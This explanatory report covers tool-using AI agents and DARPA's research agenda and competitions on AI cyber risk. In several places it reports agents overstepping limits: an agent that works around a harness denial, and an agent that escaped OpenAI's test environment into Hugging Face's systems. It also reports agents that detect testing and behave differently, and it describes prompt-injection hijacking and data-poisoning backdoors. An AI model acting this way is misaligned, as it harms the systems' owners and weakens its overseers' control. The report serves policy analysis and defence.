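# Tool-using language models and the cyber risks DARPA has flagged

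## What does it mean to give a language model tools?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on vast amounts of writing and computer code, after which it can answer questions, summarise documents or write software. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Companies now routinely connect these models to other programs, such as a web browser, a code interpreter (which runs the code a model has written) or a command line (the text window administrators use to operate a computer). This ability to act through other software is called tool access.

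A model with tool access can carry out work that a plain chatbot can only describe. Most of it is ordinary programming and office work, but some of the same actions are steps in breaking into a computer system, which is why the subject concerns DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. DARPA is a research and development agency within the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The government created it in response to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik. Its stated mission is to create and prevent "technological surprise", and it pays outside teams to show that new technologies can work. Its 2026 budget is $4.3 billion.

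DARPA's public record on tool-using models is spread across a research agenda, a competition and several funding calls rather than set out in a single warning. Following it takes some knowledge of how these systems work and of a few security terms.

### From text to action

A language model needs other software even to produce readable text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first converts the user's instructions into tokens, which are whole numbers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model's only output is more tokens, produced one at a time, which software converts back into text. According to the developer documentation of the hosting company Together AI, a bare model has no internet connection, no file system and no way to run code. If a user asks it to delete a file, it can write the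 correct command, but the file stays where it is until a person or a program runs that command.

Tool access supplies the program. Anthropic's *How tool use works* presents the arrangement as a contract between the model and an application. The developer of the application gives the model a list of available tools, with the form that each tool's inputs must take. The rest is a cycle:

1. The model writes a request in the agreed form: the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as a file name or a search phrase.
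2. The surrounding software reads the request and runs the operation.
3. The software adds the result to the conversation as text.
4. The model receives the whole conversation again, now longer, and writes either another request or an ordinary reply. An ordinary reply ends the cycle.

An agent is a model that works towards a goal in this loop, choosing an action, seeing its result and choosing again. The harness is the software that connects the model to tools, memory and permissions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it scaffolding. Aspen Digital (2026) notes in a review of the year's AI security events that a model without a harness cannot reliably run code, open files or remember earlier work.

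Other definitions of an agent emphasize independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, uses IBM's definition of agentic AI as a system that can accomplish a specific goal "with limited supervision". The amount of supervision depends partly on how the harness is set up, since it can run the tool a model requests, ask a human first, or refuse. As Together AI puts it in its documentation, "A tool request is not authorization". The company advises developers to require human confirmation for anything irreversible, such as sending money or deleting data, and to cap the number of cycles, because a model can get stuck calling the same tool with slightly different inputs.

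An agent may keep working after the harness denies one of its requests. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the model receives a rejection message as the result, then typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Users want an agent to try a different approach when a file has moved, but this is less welcome when the denial was meant to limit what the agent may do.

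Some boundaries do not depend on the model. Many harnesses run commands inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what a program or agent can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool, however. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applied only to the command-line tool that Codex provided, so tools from other suppliers had to enforce their own limits. The boundaries also depend on where a tool runs. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, while commands, file edits and control of a desktop or browser go through the customer's application, and the customer's setup determines what they can reach.

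The loop puts everything into one running text: the developer's rules, the user's request, and whatever the tools bring back, including web pages and files that strangers wrote. This matters for security because the model has to tell instructions from other material using that text alone, or nearly so. The text also has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long job fills it, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, so it tells developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness reinserts with every request.

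How well a model uses a tool depends partly on its training. Anthropic says it has trained Claude, its family of models, on thousands of successful runs with particular tools for running commands and editing files. As a result, Claude calls those tools more reliably than unfamiliar ones that do the same job, and recovers better from errors.

### Repairing a failing test

Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether a larger program behaves as it should. Suppose a website's login code fails some of its tests and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. Anthropic's documentation describes an agent doing this task in four turns.

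On the first turn the model generates a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the results, which show three failures. On the second turn the model requests two files, the login code and the tests, and the harness returns their contents as text. On the third turn the model requests a change to the login code and then another run of the tests, and all three pass. The fourth turn contains no tool request, only a short message that the bug is fixed.

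A chatbot without tools could also have helped with this repair, but the programmer would have had to paste in the code and error messages, apply the suggested correction, run the tests and report the results. The chatbot would have seen only what the programmer chose to paste, and its suggestion would have remained a guess until someone tried it. A model with tools can look for the information it needs and test its own corrections. If the first correction had failed, the test run would have produced a new error message, which the model would have used to try again.

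The harness also determines how far the agent gets. Anthropic points out that a limit of two turns would have stopped the same agent before it edited anything, leaving the programmer with a diagnosis at best. Even when the agent does make a change, that change can pass three tests and still leave the login code wrong in some way that none of them covers.

Security researchers look for flaws with the same loop used for repair. They read unfamiliar code, run it, watch how it fails and adjust the next attempt, whether they intend to report the flaw or use it. The measured improvement from giving a model tools for this work varies with the task and the harness.

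### From research browsers to coding agents

In one of the first experiments, in 2021, OpenAI researchers let a model use a calculator while it solved school word problems. Later that year OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by sending search and scrolling commands to a text-only browser. ReAct, a 2022 method from researchers at Princeton and Google, had models alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up, which is essentially the loop described above. Meta's Toolformer followed in early 2023. It learned when to call a calculator, a calendar or a search engine, using examples it had largely generated itself. That spring OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to a browser and a code interpreter, which brought tool access to users outside research labs.

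Coding agents brought the loop into everyday use. Anthropic released Claude Code, which works from a programmer's command line, in February 2025, and OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They also cited an estimate that the complexity of software tasks agents could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Agents can now complete tasks that take a person far longer than half an hour.

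### What an attack consists of

Most security terms depend on the idea of a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Official definitions are often wider. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen, and several include weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls as well as in its computers. Under those definitions, a help desk's practice of resetting passwords for anyone who telephones would be a vulnerability.

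An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for taking advantage of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate tasks, and many vulnerabilities never yield a practical exploit. The two are easy to confuse in reports of what AI systems can do.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, though definitions vary. NIST defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. In the glossary to *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a zero-day becomes a "known" vulnerability once the vendor has issued a security fix. Attackers can still look for the many systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix, so an AI system that is good at exploiting known vulnerabilities can do damage without discovering new ones.

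Bengio and colleagues describe a typical cyber operation as a sequence of tasks. Attackers begin with reconnaissance, choosing a target and learning what systems it runs. They then look for a vulnerability, prepare a way to exploit it, and break in, though many intruders get in by deceiving an employee instead. Once inside, they try to keep their access, and often to extend it to other machines, until they can achieve their goal, which may be stealing data, spying or destroying systems.

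A text-only model can explain any of these stages or draft code for them, but a person has to run the code and report the results. An agent with a command line can run the code itself. It is harder to tell whether the agent can complete the whole sequence than whether it can complete one stage, because an early mistake may spoil everything after it. Bengio and colleagues observed that most evaluations tested isolated skills, so a high score on finding vulnerabilities, for example, doesn't show whether an agent can carry out all the stages.

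### Three risks that are easy to confuse

The phrase "AI cyber risk" covers several different problems. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a short study by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, divides the subject by whether AI is a tool for offensive operations, a tool for defensive operations, or a target. It notes that these roles overlap. A search for vulnerabilities can serve offence or defence, depending on what the searcher does with the results, and a defender's AI system gives intruders another target.

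This is a good starting point, but it leaves out agents that cause a breach when nobody is attacking anyone. Elsewhere in the study, the National Academies write that generative AI offers no clear guarantees about its behaviour and that errors can spread through automated workflows, but they do not make such breaches a category. The Congressional Research Service likewise writes of attacks by agents and attacks on agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, however, asked the public for evidence on agent security in the Federal Register (2026). Besides hostile data and compromised models, its request listed the risk that models take actions that harm security even without hostile input.

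The agent that repaired the login code can illustrate all three dangers. If its user tells it to find a way into a stranger's website, AI is the weapon, and the harm comes from the user's request. The Congressional Research Service is concerned about this use because agents can do work that normally takes a team of skilled hackers, such as analysing a target or sifting stolen data.

Suppose the user is honest, but a file the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send the site's passwords elsewhere. Hiding hostile instructions in material that a model reads as data is called prompt injection. CAISI calls the result agent hijacking, and when NIST reported on early experiments, it described many current agents as vulnerable to it.

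In the remaining case, the user is honest and the files contain nothing malicious, but the agent exceeds its bounds while doing its job. When the harness denies it access to something it needs, the agent gets it in a way the user never approved.

Protection against one of these dangers may do nothing against another. Training a model to refuse hostile requests does little to prevent hijacking, where the user's request is innocent, and a filter for planted instructions will not catch an agent that oversteps without them. Sandboxes and narrow permissions help against both hijacking and overstepping. They help much less against a deliberate attacker, who can set up the harness to suit the attack and may be using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

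Real incidents do not always fit into a single category. According to Aspen Digital, OpenAI was testing its models in July 2026 on exercises in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities when an agent escaped the testing environment. It spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a huge public collection of AI models. For OpenAI, this was an agent exceeding its bounds, but Hugging Face had to investigate it like any other intrusion.

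## What has DARPA said about cyber risk from frontier AI?

DARPA's fullest public statement on these risks is *AI Forge*, published in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. It is a guide for university researchers seeking funding from the agency's programme of the same name, and it describes fifteen unsolved problems in using advanced AI for national security. Cyber risk comes up in many of them, but the guide never treats it as a separate subject.

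The other public documents contain much less detail. They include two general invitations to submit research ideas, DARPA's one-line description of a classified programme's purpose, and a few slides from and interviews with officials.

### The origins of AI Forge

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House called for DARPA to lead a research programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". These three subjects became the research thrusts of DARPA's AI Forge.

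Interpretability is the study of why an AI system behaves as it does, by examining the model's internals or analysing its behaviour from outside. AI control covers techniques for making a system do what people intend, and for correcting or stopping it when it does not. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack.

In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met at a workshop to agree on the list of problems. DARPA does not name the companies, but it describes the result as a consensus. The list therefore carries more weight than one agency's opinion, though it may be milder than some participants would have written alone.

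Matthew Marge, who manages the programme for DARPA, explains the reasoning behind it in *Frontier AI for National Security*, his slides for a conference talk in August (Marge, 2026). He says that commercial developers optimise for speed and usefulness, while national security requires "verifiable trust under fire", and that the market will not close this gap by itself. As examples of what falls in the gap, DARPA gives systems that act faster than people can supervise them, must connect securely to old government computers, or must pass strict certification.

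On 1 June 2026 DARPA asked American universities to respond to the challenges. The agency reports nearly 130 responses on its *AI Forge* web page and takes them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". The programme offers funding and access to frontier models, so the responses are better evidence that universities want those. According to the forum's website, which GovSignals runs, the research organisation Riverside Research handles the contracts, and each winning team gets twelve months to produce a demonstration. DARPA plans to revise the list of challenges every six months.

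### Agents that exceed their bounds

Two of the three thrusts, interpretability and control, deal mainly with systems that go wrong without being attacked. Most of what DARPA has published about tool access falls under these two thrusts.

The most direct passage is about interpretability. Researchers ask why a chatbot produced a particular token, but for an agent they have to explain a whole sequence of actions. DARPA lists the dangers as flawed reasoning, brittle plans, "unsafe tool invocation" and behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. It does not define unsafe tool invocation or give an example. If the agent repairing a website's login code asked to delete files when the repair did not require it, that would presumably count. A request prompted by a planted instruction could also count, but DARPA lists unsafe tool invocation alongside the agent's own mistakes.

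An agent may fail only after a long series of steps, and the cause may be an early exchange, something it read, or a gradual drift in its behaviour. DARPA wants tools that keep verifiable records of what the system did, so that investigators can find the cause without access to the model's internals. Organisations that use a model through a company's servers usually lack that access.

DARPA's proposals for containing agents are more specific. It wants researchers to design sandboxes on the "zero-trust" principle from network security, which requires users and programs to show that they have permission for what they do, even if they are already inside the network. For agents, this means that the sandbox's designers should assume the agent itself may be untrustworthy. DARPA's reasons are that an agent may have learned goals that differ from its operator's (misalignment), or may behave unpredictably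 during a long and complicated task.

In two of DARPA's examples, the risk comes from the AI system itself, without an intruder. In one, an agent that works with material at several levels of secrecy "inadvertently" leaks some of it. In the other, an automated scientist begins to act against its operator's wishes and could do physical or digital harm.

Containing an agent by having software approve every action in advance may make it too slow to be useful. DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions, while monitoring the rest afterwards and auditing samples. This would work well for plainly risky actions such as sending money, but it is harder to apply to computer security, where listing the files on a machine may be routine maintenance or the start of a break-in. DARPA first asks for sandboxes that guarantee containment, but by the end of the passage it asks only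 for the "strongest possible evidence of security" that practical trade-offs allow.

Within the sandbox, DARPA wants automatic systems that detect when an agent departs from its operator's intent and correct it immediately. These systems might override the agent's instructions, alter the model's internal activity while it runs, or revoke its tools. An agent that loses one tool may try to reach the same goal with another, as agents often do when a harness denies a request, so the system would have to recognise the agent's goal as well as the tool it was using.

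DARPA also worries about AI-generated code and data. An AI system may depend on models, data and tools from many suppliers, and agents now write some of the code. DARPA wants a record of each system from training to deployment that would let an official find out what is running, what has changed since the last version, and which parts a person wrote. Its examples are accidents, such as flawed AI-generated data that spoils the training of another model, but the same record would help uncover sabotage.

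All these protections require predicting how an agent will behave. DARPA writes that results from today's static benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance". The benchmarks leave out the complications of real operations, and a capable agent can detect that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. The agency asks for tests that change over time and subject the agent to sudden disruptions. It also wants estimates of rare catastrophic failures, which an average score conceals. An agent that works correctly 999 times in 1,000 has an excellent average, but it might expose a classified database in the remaining case.

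### Attacks on the government's own AI

The third thrust, adversarial robustness, covers attacks on AI systems. Researchers in this field used to focus on subtle changes to a system's input data, but DARPA notes that attacks now extend to "the manipulation of agentic tool-use" and multi-step campaigns against live systems. DARPA does not use the term prompt injection, but an attacker who hijacks an agent manipulates its use of tools.

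Some attacks begin before a model has any tools. An attacker who can add material to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. DARPA writes that even a very small, fixed number of manipulated files can be enough. It considers guaranteeing the integrity of data gathered from across the internet "likely intractable", so it asks for ways to limit the damage instead.

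DARPA takes a similar approach to systems that keep learning after deployment. An adversary could gradually corrupt such a system by feeding it misleading data for months. DARPA acknowledges "profound security vulnerabilities" in these systems but argues that the benefits outweigh the risks, because a system that waits for periodic retraining may adapt too slowly in a conflict. When the report identifies a danger in a useful technology, it typically asks researchers to make the technology safer rather than advising the government to avoid it.

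Groups of agents pose a further problem. An attacker who takes over one agent can use it to deceive the others, or can compromise several and coordinate them. DARPA says the attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could try to get in or interfere, "expands exponentially" when groups replace single agents.

DARPA gives no calculation for this, and whether "exponentially" is literally true depends on what one counts. If every agent can exchange messages with every other, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 45 pairs for ten agents to 4,950 for a hundred. The number of possible combinations of compromised agents does grow exponentially. There are 1,023 ways to compromise at least one of ten agents, and each additional agent roughly doubles that number. A defender cannot check every combination in a large group, which helps explain why DARPA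 wants coordination methods that still work when some participants are untrustworthy. It also wants defences that detect and isolate a compromised agent while the others keep working.

Measurement is a weakness here too. DARPA asks for shared tests of how well AI systems hold up against attackers who adapt. It wants the results to be reliable enough for officials to use in certification decisions, and the tests to meet standards familiar in cybersecurity, such as repeatability.

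### AI as the attacker

The report discusses AI as a weapon mainly in relation to adaptive adversaries. DARPA observes that skilled attackers interact with a system over time, learn its weaknesses and change their approach. Defence becomes much harder when the attacker is an AI system, which could test the target for flaws thousands of times a second.

DARPA cites no incident or measurement for that figure. Ordinary programs can already send thousands of requests a second. An AI attacker can also interpret the responses and choose a better next attempt. A large model takes time to generate each request, so an attack at this rate would probably need many copies working in parallel, or one model directing faster and simpler programs, both of which are plausible.

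DARPA asks for defences that recognise subtle probing and respond in proportion to the risk. It wants them to make attacks take more computing power and money without making the system unusable for everyone else. This is probably more realistic than trying to block every attack.

The target in this passage, however, is another AI system, as it is almost everywhere in the thrust. DARPA is asking how the AI that the government uses can survive an attack. It says very little about criminals using a commercial model to break into a hospital's ordinary computers, and none of the fifteen challenges aims to stop public models from helping them. The programme's purpose partly explains this. AI Forge is for problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve, whereas a company that sells access to a model has its own reasons to prevent crimes committed with it.

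Some of the research could still help outside government. A better sandbox would protect a bank's agent as well as an intelligence agency's, though it would not restrain attackers who set up their own harness.

A second version of the challenges followed later in 2026. According to the outline on the GovSignals site, it has nine challenges instead of fifteen and adds a fourth thrust, AI assurance, which concerns how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. One challenge is to "Enforce Authorized Bounds" on agents. Others concern adaptive adversaries and AI systems that conduct research and experiments autonomously. Misuse of public models is again not among the headings.

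Anyone looking for these documents may find unfamiliar names. DARPA explains on its *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* page that Executive Order 14434 directs it to adopt the term "super intelligence". The page now lists AI Forge as SI Forge, and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The office-wide funding calls

AI Forge belongs to DARPA's computing research office. On 20 May 2026 DARPA renamed the office from the Information Innovation Office to its earlier name, the Information Processing Techniques Office. The office regularly publishes a general call for proposals that do not fit a specific programme. These calls contain only about a paragraph on each subject, but they show what the office wants to fund.

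DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), a funding call posted on 28 November 2025 to collect proposals through most of 2026, listed "Offensive and Defensive Cyber Security and Privacy" as one of four areas of interest. Under that heading, DARPA wrote that it was using advanced AI to produce trustworthy cyber capabilities "that operate beyond human capacity and speed". DARPA wants this speed for the United States, although in AI Forge it treats an AI system that attacks at machine speed as a threat. The two positions are compatible, and a military research agency would be expected to hold both, but they show that DARPA is not writing about these capabilities as a neutral observer.

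In the same call, however, DARPA wrote, "We believe a world without software vulnerabilities is possible", and proposed working toward it with AI and formal methods. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its designers specified and nothing they ruled out. If these methods succeeded widely, an AI system good at finding vulnerabilities would have far fewer to find. Most software in use has no such proof, and a proof covers only what the designers thought to specify.

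On 21 May, the day after the renaming, DARPA paused the call because of internal reorganisation. It closed the call on 23 June with *HR001126S0001 Amendment 03* (2026), which directed researchers to a replacement. The replacement, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), is dated 22 June and accepts initial submissions until June 2027.

The new call has three areas, none with "offensive" in its title. The closest is "Inherent Security and Privacy", under which DARPA seeks both systems that are secure by design and "an asymmetric advantage in cyberspace", meaning one that opponents cannot easily match. The office may still be pursuing offensive research despite the change of title, since Marge's slides from August still list "Advantage in cyber operations" among its interests and the new call allows classified proposals.

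In the AI area of the new call, the office says it seeks to "mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". An agent that exceeds its bounds is an example of such misalignment. The old call has no direct equivalent of this sentence, though DARPA had written about danger from AI in general terms before. An earlier version of its web page *About the Information Innovation Office* described one aim as developing "techniques to mitigate the threats posed by AI systems", but did not specify which threats.

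### Bordeaux

The DARPA programme most obviously relevant to frontier AI and cyber operations is secret. DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026), a call for proposals posted on 2 March, describes the programme's background as follows: "Bordeaux will research cyber security performance in AI." DARPA otherwise says only that it wants proposals on cyber security, AI models and AI hardware.

The sentence could mean at least two things. Bordeaux might study how well AI systems perform cyber tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities or defending a network, or how well they resist attack. The mention of hardware fits the second reading slightly better, since chips can have vulnerabilities, but it also fits the first, since large models need specialised chips to run. The programme may cover both.

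DARPA asks bidders to explain how well their approach would suit the operations of "transition partner(s)", the organisations that would take over the results. The agency therefore expects somebody to use what Bordeaux produces, but the public document does not specify who, or whether they would use it for attack or defence.

The details are in an addendum classified as top secret with special access required, which means each person needs separate approval for this programme as well as a top secret clearance. DARPA allowed each organisation to nominate up to twelve people to write a proposal, all of whom had to be US citizens and work in an accredited secure facility. The research was to last 36 months in two equal phases, after three months of security preparations. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *March briefings set for top-secret program blending cyber security and artificial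 intelligence* (2026), DARPA scheduled two days of briefings for companies in mid-March.

Proposals were originally due on 15 May. On 5 June DARPA suspended the competition and told companies to stop preparing their bids. G2Xchange's *Bordeaux Program Solicitation* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks government contracts, attributes the suspension to a "system discrepancy". DARPA said it could either lift the suspension or close the competition and start a new one. It does not appear to have publicly announced either. Suspending the competition for contracts does not show that DARPA has abandoned the research.

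### What officials have said about recent models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company called it too dangerous for general release. No DARPA official appears to have commented publicly on Mythos or on the more capable models that followed it.

DARPA's closest comment on this risk came from Andrew Carney, who ran its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. He spoke to Cybersecurity Dive after the Mythos announcement for an article about such systems, saying he was "extraordinarily excited" by their performance and that the agency had not expected "a technical miracle" that would also be affordable. Former competitors commented on Mythos itself, and one of them said "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". A former Department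 of Homeland Security official gave the article's explicit warning that similar tools could give attackers an advantage.

Marge's August slides name several recent models, including Claude 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3, both from February 2026. The slides label both with "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI, but do not explain the label. They also describe Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as close to American models. These entries illustrate how fast the field is moving, and Marge does not link any of them to a cyber risk. Mythos is not on the list, although Anthropic had announced it four months earlier. A separate slide describes adversaries who "poison data" and "attack at machine speed", concerns that also appear in the AI Forge report.

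Officials elsewhere in the Pentagon have said more. In DefenseScoop's *Amid concerns sparked by Mythos*, Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, says the first word Mythos brings to mind is "success", because American industry built it and defenders can use it to write better code. She also wants vulnerabilities repaired in minutes or seconds rather than days or weeks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose responsibilities include DARPA, expected other companies' models to develop similar skills. Stone reported for Reuters in May that the Pentagon was already using Mythos to find and repair flaws in government software while phasing out Anthropic's other products. By June, Michael had publicly expressed concern about people turning models into weapons. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports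 his view that developers should prevent such misuse, which AI Forge does not warn about.

### Gaps in the public record

DARPA has not ranked the three risks or published an estimate of how likely any of them is. It has not named a model it considers dangerous, or described how skilled a model would have to be to count as dangerous. It also has not set out what developers should do before releasing a model that is good at hacking, or how open-weight models change the problem.

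The AI Forge report also contains no test results or accounts of real incidents, and its only footnote refers to the AI Action Plan. This is normal for a research agenda, which is meant to identify questions worth funding. But statements such as the one about thousands of attacks per second can therefore be cited only as DARPA's concerns, not as its findings.

These silences may not mean much, because DARPA funds research and other agencies issue security alerts. Bordeaux also shows that some of DARPA's work on AI and cyber security is classified, so the agency may have studied these subjects in detail without publishing anything. Its main public evidence about what AI systems can do with software vulnerabilities comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, whose winners it announced in August 2025.

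## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show?

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 to learn whether automated systems could find and repair vulnerabilities in real software. It chose open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this code, and hospitals, power plants and banks depend on it. DARPA ran the competition with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed technical advice and credits for their models or cloud services.

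A fully automated system of this kind is called a cyber reasoning system. DARPA had already run a contest for such systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the newer competition, systems in the earlier one attacked and defended custom-made programs, writing patches as well as exploits against their opponents. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software projects written in C and Java and gave no points for attacking anyone.

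### Six days without human help

Forty-two teams entered. The top seven in the August 2024 semifinal each received $2 million and another year to improve their systems. In the scored round of the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, writes that "human interaction was strictly prohibited", so builders could not log in to repair a system that crashed.

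The organisers copied open-source projects and planted vulnerabilities in the copies. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, basing new flaws on old ones so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines of code. The systems had to search a whole project in 16 tasks and check a recent change to a project in the other 32. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

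Systems earned points for finding a flaw only if they proved it with an input that reliably made the program crash or misbehave. A proof was worth up to two points and a patch up to six, a weighting that DARPA (2025) explained in March of that year. A patch scored only if it stopped the misbehaviour without breaking the program, and the organisers tested it against every team's proofs for the same flaw. Systems could also earn up to one point for judging whether a warning from another security tool was genuine, and up to seven for correctly grouping everything that concerned one flaw, though they lost points for a wrong grouping.

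The points for a proof or patch fell steadily to half their initial value by the deadline. In a 12-hour task, a patch scored 6 × (0.5 + hours remaining ÷ 24), so one submitted after 45 minutes earned 5.8 points and one submitted at the deadline earned 3.

The organisers also multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. Open-source maintainers are less tolerant of inaccurate reports. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer project, stopped paying for vulnerability reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. A system that was wrong half the time could therefore do well in the competition and still burden the volunteers it was supposed to help.

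### Two sets of percentages

The seven systems together found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per completed task.

The percentages given for these results vary because DARPA changed its count of the planted flaws. Andrew Carney, who ran the competition, put the total at 70 when he presented the prizes. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, he therefore gives success rates of 77% for finding flaws and 61% for patching them, and CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeated those figures. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues, who had access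 to the organisers' database, also list 63, so the higher percentages are the right ones. In September 2025, the host of *AIxCC* (2025), an episode of DARPA's podcast, was still using 70.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first reported | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
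| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

The corrected announcement also wrongly says that the teams patched 68% of "the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 they identified and 68% of all 63 that were planted. The semifinalists happened to have patched 68% of the flaws they identified, so DARPA's wording suggests that the systems had become no better at repairing what they found, when the rate had risen by 12 percentage points.

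The average time to patch also fell, from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes. Better AI models explain only part of this progress. The finalists had another year of development, much larger budgets and fewer technical restrictions. The rules changed too. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved to exist, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them.

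The totals also combine the results of seven systems, and none of them did nearly as well alone. Team Atlanta, the winner, found 43 flaws, counting both planted and real ones, and patched 31. The fourth-placed system found 28, six of them real, and patched 14, according to its builders' paper, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025). An organisation that installed one of these systems should expect something closer to these individual results than to the combined 86%.

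### What a patch cost

Carney's slides define the $152 figure as the cost of one success of any kind (a proof, a patch, a judgement about a warning or a grouping), not the cost of repairing a vulnerability. They give total spending as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. If DARPA divided that total by the number of successes, there were about 2,360 of them. Zhang and colleagues count only about 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong, so DARPA's average probably includes many duplicates.

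Team Atlanta's spending gives a more useful estimate. Its system used about $103,000 of computing and model credits and produced 31 accepted patches, or roughly $3,300 per patch, which also covers the proofs and other results. Carney later estimated "tens to hundreds of dollars" per vulnerability or patch on OpenSSF's open-source security podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), but that looks too low for distinct ones. Even $3,300 is modest, since companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars to report a single flaw. But it excludes the cost of building the system, towards which DARPA had given each finalist $2 million.

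### Flaws that nobody had planted

DARPA announced in August 2025 that the systems had also found 18 real vulnerabilities and supplied 11 patches for them. Twelve of the flaws were in Java projects and six in C projects, and all 11 patches were for Java. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws.

Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped report the discoveries to maintainers, counts 27 that engineers could reproduce. Its account, Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, adds that some of them were not security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors when it processes a bad file, and they don't regard a document that triggers such an error as an attack. Other projects had already changed the faulty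 code before the engineers checked it.

The systems found real bugs in widely used software, but at most 27 of the confirmed bugs were vulnerabilities. A system can prove automatically that a program crashes, but judging whether the crash matters also requires knowing what the program is for and who can send it input.

### Language models and older tools

Long before language models, security researchers looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is fast and needs little understanding of the program, but it works badly when inputs must follow complicated rules, because the program rejects most of them before they reach the vulnerable code. Researchers also use static analysis, in which software examines code without running it.

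All seven finalists used fuzzing. They added language models that read the code, worked out what kind of input it expected and wrote better starting inputs for the fuzzer. Five systems also used models to write inputs aimed at a suspected flaw. If one of these inputs came close to triggering the flaw, the fuzzer could vary it until the program failed. The model could also use the fuzzer's records of which code it had reached to choose what to try next.

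To patch a flaw, the systems used the same agent loop that repaired the website's login code, with the proof of that flaw as the failing test.

The teams differed in how much they left to the models. Theori, which came third, gave its agents a lot of freedom. Trail of Bits divided the work into small, fixed steps and avoided the most expensive reasoning models, while 42-b3yond-6ug used models mainly to assist conventional fuzzing. Team Atlanta ran many independent methods side by side. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's account of its winning system, describes combining language models with fuzzing, static analysis and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead to a given part of a program.

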